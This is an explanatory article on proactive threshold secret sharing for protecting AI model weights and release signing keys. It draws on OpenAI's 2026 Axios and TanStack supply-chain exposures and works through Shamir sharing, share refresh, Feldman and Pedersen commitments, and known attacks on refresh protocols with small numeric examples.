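# Proactive threshold secret sharing for AI model weights and release signing keys

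## Keys, shares and intruders who come and go

Threshold secret sharing is a cryptographic method for splitting a secret, usually a key, into shares kept by different holders. A holder is a machine or hardware module, together with the people who run it. In a t-of-n scheme, any t of the n holders can use the secret together, but t − 1 of them learn nothing about it. In a proactive scheme, the holders also replace all their shares at set intervals with new shares of the same secret, so that a share stolen before the replacement can't be combined with one stolen after it. This replacement is called a refresh, and the time between two refreshes is a period.

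Companies that develop AI models own two kinds of key that matter here. One kind signs releases, so that anyone who downloads a program or a model can check where it came from. The other encrypts the files that store the company's model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up a model. Either kind of key is only a few dozen bytes long and ordinarily exists whole in at least one place, so an intruder who reaches that place once can copy it in a moment. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI twice had to act as though an intruder had copied its signing keys.

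### Two exposures at OpenAI

The first case began outside the company in late March, when attackers took over the account of a lead maintainer of Axios, a free JavaScript library for fetching data over the web, and published two malicious packages under its name. The packages installed a remote access trojan, malware that lets an outsider control a machine. They were live for only a few hours, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, but developers download Axios more than 100 million times a week. Security experts attributed the attack to North Korean hackers.

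On 31 March an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. The job was a workflow that signed OpenAI's Mac applications on GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate and other material used to authenticate ChatGPT Desktop, the coding tools Codex and Codex CLI, and the browser Atlas. Anyone who stole this material could have signed malware as OpenAI.

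OpenAI concluded that the malware "likely" did not get the certificate out, based mostly on when the malicious code ran, when the certificate entered the job, and the order of the steps. It still treated the certificate as stolen. It hired an outside forensics firm, signed new builds with a new certificate, and reviewed everything Apple had approved under the old one and found nothing unexpected. It traced the exposure to a misconfigured workflow, which referred to third-party code by a label that can be moved to a new version and set no minimum age for new packages. Since the malicious versions lasted only hours, a waiting period of a day or two would probably have kept them out.

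OpenAI announced the exposure on 10 April but scheduled the old certificate's revocation for 8 May to give users time to update, because revocation could also stop genuine copies of its apps from opening. A thief would therefore have had an unrevoked certificate for 38 days after the malware ran. As Security.NL's *OpenAI getroffen door Axios-aanval, vervangt code signing certificaat* explains, the safeguard in the meantime was notarization, Apple's automated malware check on apps that developers submit. OpenAI had blocked new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would have refused to open a newly forged app unless the user overrode the warning.

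AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* described complaints from users worldwide that, after the deadline passed, macOS had declared the app malicious and moved it to the Trash. Editors at the German technology site heise saw the same thing happen to Atlas, and their article *Alleged malware* adds that the warning sometimes appeared on its own after a restart. Reinstalling the app fixed the problem. On Apple's developer forum, a user wondered in *Apple trashed CODEX this morning* whether Apple and OpenAI had fallen out, and an Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice. Businesses that allow only approved programs to run also had to update any rule that checked the certificate's fingerprint, according to an OpenAI help page.

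Five days after that deadline, OpenAI published a second notice, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), about another poisoned open-source library, part of a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. The malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, some of the internal code repositories those employees could access. The repositories held signing certificates for iOS, macOS, Windows and, according to the notice's Q&A, Android. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had taken "limited credential material" from them. It did not say whether this included signing keys, but said it had found no misuse of the credentials and no malware signed in its name.

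So OpenAI replaced the certificates again, with 12 June as the new deadline for Mac users. Going by the version numbers in the two notices, the Mac certificate it withdrew this time was the one it had introduced in April. After the Axios case, OpenAI had begun phasing in stricter settings for downloaded packages, but the two devices had not yet received them.

OpenAI did not establish that a signing key was stolen in either case, but it could not rule out theft, so both times it faced most of the consequences of one. Once malware has run on a machine that holds a whole key, the key's owner can no longer be sure that nobody has copied it. Joint signing by several holders would have left no whole key on the machine to copy, though a hijacked workflow might still have submitted a malicious file for the holders to sign.

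### What the keys do

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The private key is a large random number that its owner keeps secret. The owner uses it to compute a second number, the public key, and publishes that one. This computation is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the private key from the public key on an ordinary computer. The owner signs a file with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the file. Nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

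Because files can be very large, signing software first reduces each one to a hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length, and the signer signs that hash. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Model weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes, but whoever holds the signing key needs only the 32-byte hash to sign them. A signer who sees only the hash cannot tell what the file contains.

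A public key does not show who owns it, so an authority that the user's computer already trusts signs a statement, called a certificate, that the key belongs to a certain company. For Mac apps, that authority is Apple. Certificates are public, so stealing one does no harm by itself. OpenAI's notices refer to compromised certificates, but the danger is exposure of the matching private keys. When the authority revokes a certificate, it withdraws the statement, and computers that check for revocation stop accepting signatures that rely on it.

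TechRadar's *OpenAI flags third-party data issue* reports that macOS treats a valid signature as proof that the developer is verified, that nobody has tampered with the app and that the app is safe to run. The mathematics establishes only that nobody has tampered with the app since it was signed. The signature shows that the developer signed the app only if nobody else has the private key, and it does not show that the app is safe.

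Encryption of stored files uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and an encrypted file is unreadable without it. Large systems generally use two layers of encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts, or wraps, the data key. The system can store the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights, since neither is readable without the wrapping key. To read the weights, an authorised machine gets the data key unwrapped and then uses it to decrypt them locally. A lab can therefore replace the wrapping key without re-encrypting terabytes of weights, and the secret that needs the strictest protection is only a few dozen bytes long.

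Such a key is usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. A server sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature, or sends a wrapped data key and gets it back unwrapped. An intruder who takes over the server cannot steal the private key or wrapping key, but he can request signatures for as long as his access lasts. He can also use the HSM to unwrap the data key, and one successful request is enough to let him decrypt the weights.

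The word "attestation" has two meanings in this field. A release attestation is a statement that an organisation signs about a model or program, such as its file hashes, origin or test results. It deserves as much trust as the organisation and its care of the signing key. A hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip about the code and firmware it is running. The signing key is in the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for it. One procedure can use both kinds. For example, a holder might demand a hardware attestation from a server before helping it decrypt weights, and later help sign a release attestation about the same weights.

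### A stolen signing key and stolen weights

A thief with a stolen signing key can do harm only by signing something and getting somebody to install it, and investigators can find and examine every forgery. OpenAI could therefore search Apple's approvals for apps it did not recognise, block new ones, watch for misuse and then revoke the key. Revocation ends a stolen key's value, but it does not help a person who ran the forgery the week before, and it depends on computers that check. It also affects genuine software, as Mac users found out in May.

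Stolen weights cannot be revoked the way a signing key can, and a copy on someone else's disk works as well as the original. The closest public evidence of the consequences comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared such a model to a helper that "you just get to take home". A closed model runs on machines its developer controls, so the developer can place safeguards between the model and the user. Cappos said a user who has the weights can bypass those safeguards. Theft differs from open publication in that a thief may need specialised hardware and software that the publisher of an open model would supply or document, but the developer loses control of the weights in both cases. Stolen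 weights lose value as newer models overtake them, but the lab cannot speed this up.

Encrypting the weights makes their secrecy depend on the wrapping key. A thief may copy the encrypted weights this year and get the wrapping key three years later. Even if the lab has replaced that key by then, the old key still opens the thief's copy, which includes the data key wrapped under it. The lab must therefore keep a retired wrapping key secret, or destroy every trace of it, for as long as the weights are worth protecting, whereas a revoked signing key needs much less care.

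The keys also differ in what happens when their owner loses them. A lab that accidentally destroys its signing key gets a new certificate and goes through something like OpenAI's month of updates, but if it destroys the only copy of its wrapping key, it permanently loses every file that key protects. Keeping extra copies of the wrapping key guards against this but gives intruders more opportunities to steal it.

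### Splitting a key

The theory starts from that conflict between losing a key and leaking it. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) observed that a key is most secure in a single well-guarded location, but a computer breakdown or a sudden death can make it inaccessible. Spare copies reduce that risk but give a thief more places to steal the key. He wanted to divide a secret into n pieces so that any t of them recover it and any t − 1 reveal nothing about it.

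Physical locks can enforce a rule that a minimum number of people must be present, but they do it badly. Shamir borrowed a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must be unable to open at least one lock. No two groups can share that lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. There are 462 ways to choose five people out of eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

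Shamir replaced the locks with a fact from school algebra. Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general t points fix a polynomial of degree t − 1. To split a secret number s, a dealer chooses random coefficients a₁ up to aₜ₋₁ and forms

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹.

Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), the value where the curve crosses the vertical axis, and no holder receives it. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than both s and n, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p.

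In a 3-of-5 scheme with p = 101 and the secret 42, the dealer might draw 17 and 5 as the coefficients, so that f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x². The first two shares are f(1) = 64 and f(2) = 96. For holder 3, f(3) = 138, which is 37 modulo 101. Holders 4 and 5 get 89 and 50 in the same way. The dealer then erases the polynomial and the secret.

To recover the secret, holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3·64 − 3·96 + 37 = −59, then add 101 to get 42. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 work for any parabola. In the sum 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), the constant term, which is the secret, appears 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 time. The coefficient of x appears 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 times, and the coefficient of x² appears 3 − 12 + 9 = 0 times. For holders 3, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 10, −15 and 6, and 10·37 − 15·89 + 6·50 = −665, which also gives 42 after adding 7·101. In general, the multiplier for holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over every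 other holder j in the group, with the division done modulo p. Recovery is therefore a weighted sum of shares with publicly known weights, and both refreshing and joint signing depend on this.

Now suppose that a thief has the shares of holders 1 and 2, which are 64 and 96. He can test any guess at the secret by looking for a parabola that fits the guess and both shares. Every guess passes. Three of the 101 possibilities look like this:

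| Guessed secret | Parabola that fits | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 + 19x + 38x² | 64 | 96 | 2 |
| 42 | 42 + 17x + 5x² | 64 | 96 | 37 |
| 100 | 100 + 31x + 34x² | 64 | 96 | 95 |

By the recovery formula, the secret equals the third share plus 5, modulo 101, so each value of the unknown third share from 0 to 100 gives a different secret. Each possible secret fits the stolen shares with exactly one pair of coefficients. The dealer drew the two coefficients uniformly at random, so every pair was equally likely. The thief therefore knows no more about the secret than he did before the theft. More computing power would not help him, because the stolen shares contain no information about the secret.

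The remainders are essential to this. With ordinary whole numbers and no negative coefficients, a thief who saw f(1) = 64 would know that the secret is at most 64. Working modulo a prime removes such hints. A real deployment would use a prime of around 256 bits instead of 101, because even someone with no shares could guess a secret with only 101 possible values.

Shamir recommended n = 2t − 1, as in the 3-of-5 example. If accidents destroy two of the five shares, the key can still be recovered from the other three, and a thief who steals two of those three learns nothing about it. He also noted that a share is never larger than the secret. It is hardly smaller either, so splitting a terabyte of weights in a 3-of-5 scheme would produce five terabytes of shares, which is one reason to split a wrapping key instead. New holders are easy to add, since a sixth would get f(6) = 21 and the other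 five would keep their shares. Some holders can also be given more shares than others. If a company's president has three shares and each vice-president two, a threshold of three lets the president act alone and a vice-president act with any one colleague who holds a share.

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share on it, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir pointed out that the device contains no secret and so needs no protection against inspection. This is true while the device is idle, but during signing it holds the whole key, and malicious code running inside it at that moment would get the key. This is close to the situation in OpenAI's workflow on 31 March. Splitting a key for storage does not protect it during signing, so removing this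 exposure requires a method that signs without assembling the key.

The basic scheme also cannot detect false shares. If holder 3 submits 38 instead of 37, the sum comes out as 43, and the holders cannot tell from the arithmetic that this is wrong. Verifiable secret sharing fixes this by letting each holder check that its share fits the others.

### The mobile adversary

The guarantee so far depends only on how many shares are stolen, not when. An attacker learns nothing from two shares but can recover the key from three, whether the thefts happen in one night or over ten years. This is a serious weakness for a long-lived key, and *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes the attacker who exploits it.

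Earlier work on joint computation by machines that do not trust one another had allowed an adversary to corrupt only a limited group of them over the whole life of the system. Ostrovsky and Yung, who had computer viruses in mind, let the adversary move between machines. In their model, n machines work in synchronised rounds, and the adversary has unlimited computing power and a fixed number of pebbles, some fraction of n. At the start of each round he places the pebbles on whichever machines he likes. He has complete control of a machine while a pebble is on it, and can read its memory, alter it and send any messages in the machine's name. When he removes the pebble, the machine restarts from read-only memory with clean software and a new supply of random numbers. It needs the new supply because an intruder who had read the old one could predict all of the machine's later random choices.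 Given enough rounds, the adversary can corrupt every machine in the network.

In secret sharing, a mobile adversary is an attacker who may break into every share holder over time, but into fewer than t of them in any one period.

If the shares never change, the attacker can collect them one holder at a time. In the 3-of-5 example, he might break into holder 1 in January and copy its share, 64. The staff notice in February, wipe the machine, reinstall its software and restore the same share from a backup. In June he breaks into holder 2 and copies 96, and in November he breaks into holder 3 and copies 37. He then computes 3·64 − 3·96 + 37 and has the key. He never controlled more than one of the five holders at a time. The attack works even if the staff catch and repair every break-in, because the copied shares remain valid. Raising the threshold to 4-of-7 would only force him to break into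 one more holder, with no time limit.

If the holders replace all five shares between January and June, an intruder who stole a share in January can't combine it with later ones and has to start again. Ostrovsky and Yung proved that a network can keep a secret this way indefinitely against an adversary who controls few enough machines at a time. Their proof requires every honest machine to be able to erase part of its memory, and to erase its old share once it has the new one. Otherwise an intruder in June would find both January's share and June's on the same machine. A modern holder would also have to erase old shares from backups and disk snapshots, which are designed to prevent data loss. The machines must also keep refreshing their shares, because the adversary can use even a short period of inactivity to break the scheme.

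Security then depends on the adversary breaking into fewer than t holders per period. Ostrovsky and Yung justified this limit by assuming that defenders find infected machines as fast as the virus infects new ones, and they cited a study of virus spread in which the number of infections levelled off at some fraction of the network. Their model doesn't require defenders to find every intruder. The adversary chooses where he is discovered, so he can stay on one holder forever, but that leaves him one fewer pebble to use elsewhere. The assumption fails when many machines are compromised at once, as in the attack on Axios. The packages were available for a few hours, and SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines. If all five holders install the same poisoned update on the same evening, the attacker gets five shares from one period before the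 next refresh. The mobile adversary model fits an intruder who moves through a network one machine at a time, but it fits poorly when all the holders share a flaw.

Shamir had already noted in his paper that a new polynomial with the same constant term gives new shares of the same secret, and that changing the polynomial frequently stops stolen shares from accumulating. He did not say who should choose the new polynomial, and anyone who uses his method must already know the secret.

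## Refreshing the shares without changing the key

In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues have the holders change the polynomial together, without any of them learning the key. If one person chose the new polynomial, every refresh would put the whole key back on one machine. Their method simplifies an earlier one by Ostrovsky and Yung, which was designed for general joint computation among machines with a very large honest majority. For a key that has to last five years, weekly refreshes cut the time an intruder has to collect enough shares from five years to one week.

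### Adding polynomials that are zero at zero

The protocol works because shares can be added. Suppose each holder i has a share f(i) and adds to it the value δ(i) of another polynomial δ. The holders now have shares of f + δ, whose secret is f(0) + δ(0). If δ(0) = 0, the shares have changed but the secret is still f(0).

The holders therefore need a random polynomial of degree t − 1 that is zero at x = 0 and that no one knows. Each of them supplies part of it. Holder i draws t − 1 random coefficients and forms

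δᵢ(x) = b₁x + b₂x² + … + bₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹,

which has no constant term. It privately sends δᵢ(1) to holder 1, δᵢ(2) to holder 2, and so on, and keeps δᵢ(i) for itself. Each holder adds up the values it has received, its own included, and adds the total to its share. It then erases the old share and everything it used in the calculation.

In the 3-of-5 example, where all arithmetic is modulo 101, the five holders might draw these polynomials:

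| | Polynomial | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Holder 4 | Holder 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 | 12x + 70x² | 82 | 1 | 60 | 57 | 93 |
| From holder 2 | 50x + 9x² | 59 | 35 | 29 | 41 | 71 |
| From holder 3 | 81x + 33x² | 13 | 92 | 35 | 44 | 18 |
| From holder 4 | 9x + 60x² | 69 | 56 | 62 | 87 | 30 |
| From holder 5 | 80x + 38x² | 17 | 9 | 77 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 30x + 8x² | 38 | 92 | 61 | 46 | 47 |
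| Old share | 42 + 17x + 5x² | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |
| New share | 42 + 47x + 13x² | 1 | 87 | 98 | 34 | 97 |

The new shares of holders 1, 2 and 3 give 3·1 − 3·87 + 98 = −160, which is 42 after adding 2·101. A thief who copied 64 and 96 before the refresh and 98 after it gets 3·64 − 3·96 + 98 = 2. His answer is off by 61 modulo 101, the amount by which holder 3's share changed. He doesn't know that amount, which could have been any number from 0 to 100.

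Honest holders who accidentally mix old and new shares also get a wrong answer, so they have to agree on which period they are in. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) uses the same kind of refresh for a group of servers that jointly compute a keyed function of a client's hidden input. It ties every request to a certificate for one period so that shares from different periods can't enter the same calculation.

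### Proving the zero

So far the protocol is safe only if every holder follows it. An intruder who controls holder 4 could add a constant 5 to its polynomial. Every share would rise by 5, and the shares would still be consistent with each other, but the secret would become 47. By the time anyone tried to use the key, the honest holders would have erased the old shares, and the original key would be lost. The intruder could also send values that lie on no single polynomial, and then different groups of three holders would compute different keys.

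The holders need a way to check a polynomial without seeing it. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, gave one for ordinary secret sharing. In earlier schemes, the dealer had to prove that the shares were valid through a back-and-forth exchange. Feldman wanted holders to be able to check their shares without replying to the dealer, which would suit even a secret shared among an entire nation.

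His method, in its most common version, uses a second prime q, chosen so that p divides q − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo q repeat after exactly p steps. For p = 101, q = 607 and g = 8 will do. Anyone can quickly compute gᵃ modulo q from a, but for primes of realistic size nobody knows a practical way to get back from gᵃ to a on an ordinary computer. This is the discrete logarithm problem. A dealer whose polynomial is f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ publishes a commitment to each coefficient, A₀ = g^a₀, A₁ = g^a₁ and so on. Holder i accepts its share if

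g^f(i) = A₀ · A₁^i · A₂^(i²) · … · Aₜ₋₁^(iᵗ⁻¹)  (mod q).

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to f(i) = a₀ + a₁i + a₂i² + …. With this check, the holder tests its share against the dealer's polynomial without learning any coefficient.

In a refresh the constant term should be zero. Since g⁰ = 1, the senders leave out A₀ and the recipients start the product at A₁. A polynomial with any other constant term fails the test. For example, holder 1 drew 12x + 70x² and publishes 8¹² = 330 and 8⁷⁰ = 7, both modulo 607. Holder 2 received the value 1 from holder 1 and computes 330² · 7⁴ = 8 modulo 607, which matches 8¹. If holder 1 had secretly added a constant term of 5, holder 2 would have received 6, and 8⁶ is 527 modulo 607, which does not match the computed 8.

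The holders can also compute commitments to the new polynomial by multiplying the current polynomial's commitments by those of all the refresh polynomials. A₀ stays the same. In signature schemes based on discrete logarithms, A₀ = gˢ is the public key for the secret s, so Feldman's method publishes nothing new about a signing key, and anyone can check that the refresh has not changed the key.

Publishing gˢ creates a risk for a key with no public half, because an attacker can then test guesses at s. Herzberg and colleagues note that some partial information, such as the last binary digit of s, may also leak even if the discrete logarithm problem is hard. They suggest hiding the real secret inside a longer number before sharing it, or using a different kind of commitment.

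That alternative comes from *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992). It needs another number h, a power of g whose exponent nobody knows. The dealer draws a second random polynomial with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, and publishes g^a₀ · h^c₀, g^a₁ · h^c₁ and so on. Each holder receives a value u from the first polynomial and a value v from the second, and tests whether gᵘ · hᵛ equals the product of the published numbers raised to the same powers as before. This doubles the length of each share. In a refresh, the sender can give both polynomials a constant term of zero, so the product again starts at the second published number.

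For any guess at a coefficient a, exactly one value of c fits the published number, so the number reveals nothing about a, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The dealer, however, can cheat if he knows the exponent of h, because he can then open a commitment to any value he likes. Conversely, if he can open the same commitment as both (a, c) and (a′, c′), he can compute that exponent, which is (a − a′)/(c′ − c). The holders must therefore choose h by a procedure that leaves nobody knowing its exponent.

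Pedersen pointed out that the two methods have opposite weaknesses against unlimited computing power. Feldman's commitments stop even a dealer with such power from passing off inconsistent shares, but an observer with it could find the secret. Pedersen's hide the secret from that observer but would let the dealer cheat. No scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can avoid both weaknesses. To see why, suppose that two holders in a 3-of-5 scheme have valid shares, and that no dealer, however powerful, could have made an inconsistent one. Then any number that passes holder 3's test must lead to the right key, so the two holders, given enough computing power, can try numbers until one passes and recover the key without holder 3.

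For stored weights, Pedersen's commitments look better than Feldman's. If somebody solves the discrete logarithm problem in ten years, a thief who had kept a copy of Feldman's old commitments could compute the wrapping key from them. With Pedersen's, the break would only let a corrupt holder cheat from then on, and the lab could respond by changing its software.

### Settling accusations

In the full protocol, each holder broadcasts one signed message containing the period number, its commitments, and the values for the other holders, each encrypted so that only its recipient can read it. Every holder then decrypts its own values and runs the tests. If it finds no problems, it broadcasts an acceptance. Once every holder has accepted, they all update their shares.

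Everyone can see some faults, such as a wrong period number, two conflicting messages with valid signatures from the same holder, or silence. But only the recipient can see that an encrypted value fails its test. Suppose holder 2 complains that holder 4 sent it 57 when the commitments require 56. Holder 4 may have cheated, or it may be honest and holder 2 may be lying to get it removed.

Holder 4 can defend itself by publishing the value it sent and the random numbers used to encrypt that value. The others repeat the encryption, compare the result with the encrypted value that holder 4 broadcast, and test the published value against the commitments. If both checks pass, holder 2 made a false accusation. If either fails, or if holder 4 stays silent, holder 4 is at fault. Publishing the value does no damage. If holder 4 is honest, the false accusation shows that the intruder controls holder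 2 and so already had the value.

Once they have settled every accusation, the honest holders all have the same list of offenders. They leave the offenders' polynomials out of the sum and ask the system's administrators to reboot the machines. Without holder 4's row, the total in the example becomes 21x + 49x², which is still zero at x = 0. The honest holders must all leave out the same polynomials. If holder 2 alone left out holder 4's row, its new share would be 87 − 56 = 31, and the recovery formula would give 3·1 − 3·31 + 98 = 8 instead of 42.

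### Restoring a lost share

A machine that has crashed or that the administrators have just wiped has no share to refresh, and an intruder may have altered other shares without anybody noticing. If the holders did nothing about missing and altered shares, an intruder could destroy the key by ruining three of the five shares one at a time. He could steal the key in the same gradual way if the shares were never refreshed.

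To find such damage, Herzberg and colleagues have every holder keep a public list of g raised to each holder's current share. The holders update the list at each refresh using the commitments. At the start of the next refresh, they all broadcast signed copies of their lists and take the majority's version as correct. A holder whose entry for its own share disagrees with the majority needs a new copy of its share. Holders can also use the list to detect a false share when they pool their shares to recover the key, a check that Shamir's basic scheme lacks.

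To restore a lost share, the other holders mask their own shares with a random polynomial that is zero at the recipient's position. If they sent their shares unmasked, the recipient would have the key. Suppose holder 4 has lost its new share, 34. Each of the others draws a random polynomial that is zero at x = 4 and distributes its values, as in a refresh. Say the polynomials add up to 2 + 6x + 11x², which is 202 at x = 4, or zero modulo 101. Holders 1, 2 and 3 add the sum's values at their positions, 19, 58 and 18, to their shares, 1, 87 and 98, and send the results, 20, 44 and 15, to holder 4.

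Holder 4 now has three points on a parabola that agrees with the real one only at x = 4. Using the multipliers 1, −3 and 3, it computes its share as 20 − 3·44 + 3·15 = −67, which is 34 modulo 101. If it tries to compute the key from the same points, it gets 3·20 − 3·44 + 15 = −57, which is 44 modulo 101. This is the key plus 2. Because the 2 is random and unknown to holder 4, holder 4 learns nothing about the key or anyone else's share. An intruder watching two of the other holders, but not holder 4, learns nothing about the restored share. The full protocol adds commitments here too, to stop corrupt holders from planting a false share.

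### What the intruder can learn

Every holder contributes to a refresh, but one random contribution is enough to make the total random. Suppose that four of the five holders use a faulty random number generator and the intruder can predict their polynomials. Holder 3's polynomial is truly random, and the intruder hasn't seen it. Subtracting the other four from the total leaves holder 3's polynomial, 81x + 33x², but for all the intruder knows it could be any of 101² = 10,201 polynomials. Exactly one choice of holder 3's coefficients produces each possible total, so every total is equally likely. Pedersen proved the corresponding result for holders who choose a new secret together by adding up their contributions.

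A thief who is absent during the refresh therefore gains nothing from combining old and new shares. Suppose he stole 64 and 96 from holders 1 and 2 before the refresh, and 98 and 34 from holders 3 and 4 after it. Each possible key fixes one parabola through the two old shares and another through the two new ones. The difference between these parabolas is zero at x = 0, so it is one of the 10,201 totals that the refresh could have produced, all equally likely. The four stolen shares therefore rule out none of the 101 possible keys. In practice the thief also sees the commitments and the encrypted messages, so the guarantee is only as strong as the encryption and, with Feldman's method, the discrete logarithm problem.

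An intruder who is inside a machine while it refreshes can read both its old share and its new one, because the machine needs the old share to compute the new one. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count that machine as compromised in both periods. In a 3-of-5 scheme, an intruder who controls two holders during a refresh has reached the limit the scheme can tolerate for both the period before the refresh and the period after it.

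Nikov and Nikova (2005), in *On Proactive Secret Sharing Schemes*, found that if one counts such a holder in only one of the two periods, an intruder can break the 1995 protocol and several of its successors just by reading what passes through the machines he controls. Suppose he stole holder 1's share, 64, before the administrators removed him from that machine. At the next refresh he controls holders 2 and 3, where he sees the totals 92 and 61. Since he also knows that the refresh polynomial is zero at x = 0, he can work out that it is 30x + 8x² and that the refresh added 38 to holder 1's share. This updates the stolen share from 64 to 1, and he combines it with the current shares of holders 2 and 3, 87 and 98, to recover the key.

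Under the 1995 rule, this intruder has broken into three holders in the earlier period and exceeded the limit, so the attack does not contradict the proof. But it does mean that the people running the system can't clean one machine just before a refresh, find intruders in two others just after it, and conclude that the limit of two was never exceeded. An intruder who stays within the limit, controlling only holders 2 and 3 throughout, still learns how everyone else's share has changed, but he has no other share to apply the changes to.

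The machines' own communication keys also need to be changed regularly. Holders use them to sign and decrypt messages to one another, and an intruder can steal them along with the shares. If these keys never changed, an intruder who had broken into holders 1, 2 and 3 over the years could keep decrypting the refresh messages sent to them. He would then have at least two values of each refresh polynomial besides the zero at x = 0, which is enough to work out the whole parabola and update every share he had stolen.

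Each refresh begins with new communication keys. Each holder generates a new key pair, signs the new public key with its old private key, and announces it. A thief with the old private key can also announce a key in the holder's name, but then there are two conflicting announcements with valid signatures, so everyone knows that the holder's machine needs a reboot. After a reboot, the machine generates its own key pair, and the administrators install its public key on the other holders. The administrators must be trusted to install the right software and public keys, but they never handle a secret. The holders then restore any lost shares before refreshing all of them.

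### Why there must be at least 2t − 1 holders

An intruder who can't steal the key may still try to stop the holders from refreshing or using it. In the worst case he controls t − 1 of them and makes them all go silent, or wipes them. This leaves n − (t − 1) honest holders. They need t correct shares between them in order to use the key and to restore the missing shares, so n − (t − 1) must be at least t, which gives

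n ≥ 2t − 1.

The majority votes also require n to be at least 2t − 1. When holders compare their lists of public values, the honest ones must outnumber the corrupt ones, so n − (t − 1) must be greater than t − 1.

A 3-of-5 scheme only just meets the condition. If two holders fail, the other three can leave them out, refresh, and rebuild both missing shares when the machines come back. In a 3-of-4 scheme, two corrupt holders would still learn nothing about the key, but the two honest holders could not use the key without them. If the intruder erased the two shares he controlled, the key would be permanently lost. For this guarantee, the 1995 protocol also requires a common clock and a broadcast channel that reaches every holder at once.

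Some systems don't require an honest majority. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* presents one such variant and explains that most research assumes an honest majority mainly because corrupt participants then can't prevent the protocol from finishing. A lab can reasonably give up that guarantee for a signing key, which it can replace. Giving it up for a wrapping key is hard to justify unless the lab keeps a separate backup.

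### Refreshing without unproven assumptions

Since weights may stay valuable for years, a lab might prefer a refresh that doesn't depend on the discrete logarithm problem. Cryptographers call such schemes information-theoretic, or unconditional, because they stay secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Adding a refresh to them has proved hard.

In these schemes, holders check their shares against one another's. The dealer chooses a symmetric polynomial f(x, y), meaning f(x, y) = f(y, x), with the secret at f(0, 0). Holder v receives the one-variable polynomial f(x, v). Holders 2 and 5, for instance, can each compute f(2, 5), and if their answers differ, somebody has cheated. To recover the key, holder v contributes only the number f(0, v), which works like an ordinary Shamir share.

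To refresh, each holder deals a random symmetric polynomial δ(x, y) and has to prove, without commitments, that δ(0, 0) = 0. In the first scheme of this type, which Stinson and Wei published in 1999, each sender broadcast the polynomial δ(x, 0), so everybody could see that it was zero at x = 0. D'Arco and Stinson later noticed that this also reveals how much each holder's number changes, because δ(0, v) is the change to holder v's number and, by symmetry, equals δ(v, 0). In the example, the holders would in effect have published the totals 38, 92, 61, 46 and 47. Anyone who had stolen 64 from holder 1 in January could add 38, and then add the next published amount at each later refresh, so the stolen share would never go out of date.

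D'Arco and Stinson proposed a replacement with asymmetric polynomials, in which each holder receives two polynomials, f(x, v) and f(v, y). Nikov and Nikova broke it in much the same way. Senders in this version also broadcast δ(x, 0), which reveals how f(v, 0) changes for every holder v, and the numbers f(v, 0) are enough to recover the key. The attack works even under the stricter 1995 rule for counting intruders. All these schemes are safe against an intruder who never moves, so testing them only against a fixed set of corrupt holders would not have revealed the flaw.

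Nikov and Nikova also describe a repair that avoids the broadcast. The holders deal random symmetric polynomials δ(x, y) of one degree lower, with no condition on the constant term, and multiply their sum by (x + y). The product is zero at (0, 0) whichever polynomials they choose, so they don't have to prove that it is. But the repair tolerates fewer break-ins, because t − 1 corrupt holders could work out the lower-degree δ completely. The intruder must therefore never control more than t − 2 holders.

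For refreshes that share a zero, they give two general conditions. Let b be the number of corrupt holders per period, with b no greater than t − 2. A scheme that relies on computational assumptions needs n ≥ t + b, and an information-theoretic one needs n ≥ t + 2b. The first condition ensures that t correct shares remain after b holders drop out. The second is stricter because no commitments show which shares are false. If b of the n shares are false and another b are missing, at least t of the remaining n − 2b are needed to determine the right polynomial. With two corrupt holders, the smallest schemes are therefore 4-of-6 in the computational case and 4-of-8 in the information-theoretic one, whereas the 1995 protocol needs only 3-of-5 under its stricter way of counting.

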